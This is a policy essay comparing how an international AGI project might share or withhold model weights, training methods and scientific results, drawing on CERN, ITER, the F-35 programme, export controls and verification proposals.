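Governments could also start with an agency that inspects AI projects and leave a joint laboratory for later. The agency would not have to own a model or decide who gets the weights. Ho and colleagues described such an agency separately from the two research projects they proposed. It would set safety standards and might check whether countries followed them.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that inspecting a finished model may be too late because the model could become dangerous during training. They want one closely watched facility where training can be stopped at the first signs of danger. However, inspectors could also visit during training, and their proposed consortium would need inspectors anyway to verify that nobody else was training a large model. Forethought's plan also requires verification, since a country in good standing must show that it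 has not exceeded the limit on computing power.

A project that claims a monopoly therefore needs inspection to begin before it does or at the same time. The bridge-power partnership and the European institution could start without inspection, because they do not ask other countries to stop. Ho and colleagues warn that inspection would be hard to negotiate, because states may fear that inspectors will learn their secrets or that rivals will cheat. Governments never agreed on a way to verify the treaty banning biological weapons, though large data centres are easier to find than a small biological laboratory.

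### No government has adopted a design

As of October 2026, no government appears to have adopted any of these proposals, though Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the EU has also committed more than €20 billion to computing for AI, including five "gigafactories" that are each due to have over 100,000 specialised chips by 2027.

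These sites could supply a joint project with computing power, but they are not a joint project themselves. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the EU's smaller "AI factories" have no common research strategy, and that the people who designed their governance did not have very powerful models in mind. Nobody has yet had to settle who would own a jointly trained model or which governments could hold its weights.

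Bostrom's model needs the least change from how AI is developed now, since private companies with investors from many countries already lead the field. It would still require the host government to promise not to nationalise these companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. Forethought published its draft in case political opinion changes suddenly and leaders want to set up a project quickly, which would leave them little time to find the gaps in the draft's voting rules.

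## Which rule could an AGI project adopt?

Neither CERN's rule nor ITER's would work unchanged for an AGI project. CERN's would require the project to publish knowledge that its sponsors want to keep from rival armies, and ITER's would give every member a claim to the model itself. The sponsors could instead share all knowledge, but only among themselves. The most workable option is a separate rule for each kind of knowledge, so that the project publishes its science, for example, but gives nobody a copy of the model weights. The sponsors would need a body they all trust to sort the knowledge, which allies could set up much more easily than rivals.

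Neither treaty was written with AI in mind, so any claim about what their rules on results, licences, export controls or withdrawal would require of an AGI project is an inference from the wording. Published arguments are the source for the claims that AGI would have great military value, that nobody can take back published weights, and that the United States and China could not run such a project together.

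### The argument against CERN's rule

CERN must publish its results and may not work for military requirements. The argument against using this rule for AGI has three premises:

1. The results of an AGI project would have military value.
2. Publication would give them to everyone.
3. Governments with security interests will not pay for that.

If all three are true, the governments best able to pay for an AGI project would not fund one under CERN's rule.

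The claim about military value is the easiest to defend. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees a "serious disanalogy" between advanced AI and projects such as CERN and ITER, because AI matters far more to national security. Armies are already interested in much weaker models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models with published weights, cites a November 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a model for military use on Meta's Llama.

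Not every AI project has this problem. In October 2026, CERN and the French company Mistral AI announced plans to build Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions and meant to replace some of the algorithms that identify particles. Marchandon's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model* quotes CERN's chief information officer as saying the partnership's work could "be shared". A model that recognises particles is of little use to an army, so CERN's rule suits it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI", and the rule could suit any version that stays within a harmless field. An AGI project would be building a general model, so its main product would have military value even if many of its theorems did not.

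Publishing the weights would give the model to anyone with enough computers to run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publishing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists could use the weights too and nobody could take them back. Licence terms offer little protection. Llama's licence bans most military uses, but the ban did not stop the Chinese researchers.

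An AGI project exists to build the model, so it is more natural to call the weights its main result than a tool. CERN's duty to publish "results" would then cover them, though a lawyer might argue that the weights are a tool, like an accelerator, and therefore exempt. The project would also have to publish what it discovered about training.

Another objection is that secrecy would protect only a short lead, since open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. This is a good argument for publishing training methods after a delay, but a weaker one for publishing weights, because that would give the model to a terrorist group that could never train one itself. A few months may also matter a great deal. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI is rapidly improving itself.

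Secrecy sometimes lasts longer than expected. In 1940, before governments required it, physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that could have helped someone build an atomic bomb. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), German scientists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and concluded that it would not work well in a reactor. If they could have read the correct results, their programme might have gone very differently. But Szilard and his colleagues were lucky that the Germans made this mistake, and an AI developer can usually repeat a failed experiment faster than a physicist could in 1940.

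The claim that governments won't pay is the weakest of the three, because they have paid for open research that armies could use, including CERN's. However, turning CERN's physics into a weapon would have taken many steps, whereas an army could use a published AGI model at once. A government that is behind in AI might still pay for publication, since its companies and army would get a better model than they could build themselves. If the leading government paid, it would mainly be helping others catch up.

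Publication might also reassure rivals. If everyone can see what a project has built, no government needs to race for fear that the project has made a secret breakthrough. But a member could run a secret programme at home that built on the published work. A project can also give rivals some reassurance without publishing the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that rival countries could increase their investments in a joint project step by step, each matching the others. The more each country puts in, the less likely it is to be hiding another project of similar size. A leading government would probably prefer this to giving its rivals the model. The argument against CERN's rule therefore holds for the model, though not for all the science the project produces.

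### Four problems with ITER's rule

The licences that ITER's members owe each other would cause most of the trouble for an AGI project.

The knowledge-sharing rules at CERN and ITER depend on the field of use, but a general-purpose model has no fixed field. The same copy could be used to do cancer research and to plan an air raid. The members could still agree on a licence that limits use to fields such as medicine or education, but a member with its own copy would have to enforce those limits on itself.

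Much of the valuable knowledge would also start as companies' secrets. If the project hired existing AI companies, as Forethought proposes, ITER's annex would give the other members only weak rights to the training methods those companies brought with them. This problem would shrink over time, because AI methods change quickly and the members would have better rights to anything the companies developed under contract.

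The members would have a much stronger claim to the weights. The project would generate them in carrying out the treaty, and the annex in the Official Journal of the European Union counts documented secrets as intellectual property, which would cover a file of weights. Each member could therefore claim a free licence to use the weights for research and to pass them on to its own institutes. A licence alone wouldn't give a member a copy, but the annex also requires each member to ensure that the others have access to what it generates. So ITER's rule would protect old training methods, which rivals could rediscover within a year or two, while spreading copies of the model.

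If several members trained the model together and nobody could separate their contributions, they would own it jointly under ITER's annex. They would then have to agree on how each could use it, although the project's founders had hoped the annex would settle that.

In an AGI project, ITER's exception for export controls could cancel the duty to share. Each government writes its own export laws and would have more reason to withhold an AGI model than a fusion component.

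On 12 June 2026, the United States used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the problem minor. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular advanced model, and warns that companies may also have to control software that sends requests to such a model automatically. The exception could therefore block shared use as well as the transfer of copies. A treaty could require each member to exempt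 the project from its export laws, but governments may refuse to give up that power over technology they consider vital.

Finally, ITER's licences outlast membership, so under the same rule a country that left an AGI project could keep a copy of the weights. It would still have to use them peacefully, but nobody would have the right to check whether it did.

ITER's notice period would also be too long. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so a departing member could keep collecting new models for one to two years. The copies it kept would lose their advantage as better models appeared, perhaps within a year, but could remain dangerous for much longer.

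### Sharing use instead of copies

The members could avoid several of these problems by sharing use of the model rather than copies of it. Sastry and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, customers across the participating countries use the model through structured access. In the other, the project transfers the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which run the model for local customers. Sastry and colleagues warn that doing this securely would be extremely difficult. With structured access, the project could cut off a member that withdrew and limit what each ministry or company did with the model, though it would not recognise every military request.

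The members would then depend on whoever controlled the computers. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that America's allies lost access to Fable 5 as a side effect of a domestic decision, and that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". He still thinks deals to secure access are the best hope, but warns that they will not work in every scenario. A project could run its service from several member countries so that no single government could cut off everyone's access, though each extra site would be another place to steal the weights from.

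Members would also learn less than they do at ITER, because a country that only used an AGI model would not learn how to train one. That is an advantage for a government worried about the spread of AGI, but a government that joined to build up its own industry would have less reason to pay.

### Sharing secrets among members only

Allies could also share everything with each other and nothing with outsiders. Belfield suggests the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads it, and allies including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands share the costs. These allies are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, and a country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how soon it gets access. So even in this programme, the allies do not share everything equally. Belfield also notes that it has become notorious for delays and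 rising costs.

Sharing everything within the project would make leaks like Urenco's more likely. The public would also get none of the science and have no way to check the project.

Among rivals, this arrangement would give the model to the army each country feared most. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", citing AI's military importance and the risk of espionage and theft. He was also a main author of an earlier, more hopeful paper by Sastry and colleagues. They suggested that a joint project could eventually calm an AI arms race if the countries' interests were sufficiently aligned, but also warned that an oppressive government could take over a single organisation in control of AI.

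### A separate rule for each kind of knowledge

An AGI project could combine parts of these rules as follows:

- **Model weights:** The project keeps them, and members use the model through a service.
- **Training methods:** Only the staff and auditors who need them can see them. The project reviews every year which older methods it can publish.
- **Safety methods:** The project publishes them unless they would make rivals' models much more capable.
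- **Results of danger tests:** The project publishes its findings but not the prompts or working attacks.
- **Software flaws:** The project tells the people who maintain the software, and publishes once they have had time to repair it.
- **Computing plans:** Inspectors see them, but the public does not.
- **Scientific results:** The project publishes them after a short delay, as ITER does, unless a panel finds that a result is too dangerous.

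Sorting knowledge in this way has a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that restricts research by category, though it aims to stop the research rather than share it. A body set up by the treaty could change the categories, which include better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. The draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made data on atomic weapons and the production of nuclear fuel secret from the start but let a commission release data if it decided that publication would not harm national security.

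Under the 1946 law, officials could keep knowledge secret by doing nothing. An AGI project could reverse this for scientific results by publishing each one after 90 days unless the panel objected. Weights and training methods would stay secret by default, but not necessarily forever. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a project could publish a model's weights if the risk seemed low enough, perhaps once more capable models existed.

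A government that controlled the panel could classify an embarrassing safety result as dangerous, and if every member had a veto over publication, the most secretive member would set the policy for all. The project could limit these risks by choosing panel members from several countries, requiring a majority vote to withhold a result, and publishing the number of results withheld.

The panel would also make mistakes. It might judge a finding about protein folding harmless, only for someone to use it to design a toxin. Forethought describes its draft treaty as an interim arrangement, which members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A project with separate rules would need to revise them much more often, because its founders could not predict everything the model would discover.

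### Checking a promise to stay civilian

Under any of these rules, the project could also promise to do no military work, or its members could promise to use the model only for peaceful purposes. The project's promise would be easier to verify because it would cover only one organisation. Auditors could look for contracts with defence ministries and for work to military specifications. An independent assessor examines ITER every two years with full access to its staff, books and records, although the assessor's job is to judge how well it is managed.

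Auditors may eventually be able to check the model's training too. Bucknall and colleagues discuss methods for verifying whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. If these worked, the project could show that it had used the data it declared, though it would be harder to prove that it had used nothing else. Even if the project passed every check, an army could later use the model.

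A peaceful-use obligation on the members would cover that army, so it would do more to keep the model civilian if the members obeyed it. But auditors would have to know what each government did with the model. Rivals have accepted some intrusion of this kind before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues describe, countries let each other fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before it took off.

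By analogy, auditors of a shared model might see how many requests each ministry had made on certain subjects without reading the requests. The members would have to trust the software that sorted the requests. The model would also have to run on computers that the auditors could inspect, because a member with its own copy could run it on a closed military network.

Many governments would reject a complete ban on military use, but they might accept a narrower one. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of an AGI project could promise not to use the model to design biological weapons or to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These promises, combined with a rule that the project itself do no military work, would probably be the most restrictive arrangement that governments with large armies would accept,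 though it would still allow most military uses.

### Five test cases

The four options lead to different outcomes when members or outsiders make demands on the project.

| Situation | CERN's rule | ITER's rule | Secrets among members | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry requests the model | It can download the weights, but the project may not adapt them for it | It may use the model only for peaceful purposes | It gets the model | It can use the service, except for banned purposes |
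| A safety method also raises capability | Everyone gets it | Everyone can read about it after a delay, and members get licences | Only members get it | The panel weighs the safety gain against the help to rivals |
| A member withdraws | It keeps whatever is public | It also keeps its licences and copies | It keeps what it has learned, unless the treaty requires it to return copies | It loses the service |
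| Outsiders demand proof of safety | They can test the weights | They can read the published science | They have to trust the members | They get test results and independent audits |
| A contractor won't reveal its methods | Its old secrets stay secret | The project can use old secrets it needs, but other members have few rights to them | The contract decides | It must show safety-related methods to auditors or lose the contract |

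Suppose the defence ministry wants the model's help shooting down missiles. Under ITER's rule, it could argue that this is a peaceful purpose. It might also ask a civilian ministry to put its questions to the model and pass on the answers. Article 20 covers "material, equipment or technology", and an answer such as a list of radar sites that need repair is arguably none of these. Separate rules would allow missile defence because it is not on the list of banned uses, but the project could at least see that the ministry was using the model.

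If the project found a way to halve how often models deceive their users, and the method also cut the cost of training by a tenth, the panel should probably publish it. Less deception by models everywhere would be worth more to the members than a slightly larger lead. If the method cut the cost by nine-tenths, publication could allow many more developers to build dangerous models. The panel might then keep the method secret for a time and publish only a test for deception. CERN's rule would not allow the panel to withhold the method. In either case, members who kept the method to themselves could still be harmed by accidents with other countries' models.

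When a country withdraws from an AGI project, no rule can make its engineers forget what they have learned, so the project can only control copies and access. ITER discourages withdrawal by requiring a departing member to pay its share of the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of the dismantling cost. An AGI project could copy this rule, but the bill would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage by leaving.

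CERN's rule would give outsiders the best evidence of an AGI model's safety, because they could test the model without asking permission. ITER has to obey French laws on nuclear safety and licensing, so it can't just declare its reactor safe. An AGI project could similarly put itself under its host country's regulator, though foreigners might not trust that regulator.

Independent audits have the same weakness, but new technology may help. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing ways for outsiders to check how well a developer protects its weights without seeing the weights. Sastry and colleagues hope for "zero-knowledge" proofs, which would let the project prove certain claims about a training run without revealing sensitive details. Until researchers develop these methods further, outsiders would mostly have to trust the auditors.

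CERN's duty to publish covers its own results but not its suppliers' existing secrets. Under that rule, an AGI project could publish a model without being able to explain how its contractor had trained it. ITER's rules are more useful here because they require companies to declare their existing intellectual property before they win a contract. An AGI project should copy this requirement, and also insist that auditors can see any method that affects safety and that the project can keep using a method after it changes contractor. A company with a much better model than its competitors might refuse these terms, and the project might then have to give in.

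### One state, allies or rivals

If one state runs the project, it has no members to share secrets with or grant licences to. Its government could still adopt separate rules by law, as the United States has done for nuclear data, or promise to publish its science. But the government could change its mind without asking anyone, so other countries would have less reason to rely on the promise. In the test cases, its defence ministry would almost certainly get the model, since the same government would control both. Independent audits would matter more than in a joint project because no partner government could demand to see a safety test. Forethought thinks that an international project would limit the power of any one country better than an American government project would.

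Separate rules would suit allies best. They could agree on a panel and on auditors with security clearance, and might not object to each other's armies using the model for most purposes. The smaller members would worry mainly about losing access. They would need a guarantee like the one that entitles Urenco and Areva to centrifuges, and an export-control exception that applied only to transfers outside the group. They might have enough influence to get both. Forethought points out that countries essential to making advanced chips could threaten to stop supplying the United States. A member that withdrew would have no copy of the weights, so the others would mostly have to worry about what its engineers knew.

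None of the four options solves the problem of the weights if the members are rivals. CERN's rule would give the model to both sides' armies. ITER's rule and sharing all secrets among members would both give each rival a copy. With a shared service, one side would depend on computers that the other could seize or switch off. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would give each rival a veto by starting a large training run only when every party had approved it, but they call such mechanisms highly speculative. A country would also need to know a good deal about a run before approving it, and that information could be sensitive. Even if the chips worked, the rivals would still have to decide who could use the finished model.

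Rivals could still apply separate rules to knowledge that is less useful to armies. They could publish scientific results, develop verification tools in the open, agree on standards for protecting weights and report software flaws to the people who can fix them. This would be a joint research programme rather than an AGI project, and each government could keep building its own models. Contractors' secrets would cause less trouble because the programme would not need the best training methods. If the programme went well, the rivals could gradually invest more in it, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, before deciding whether to train a model together.
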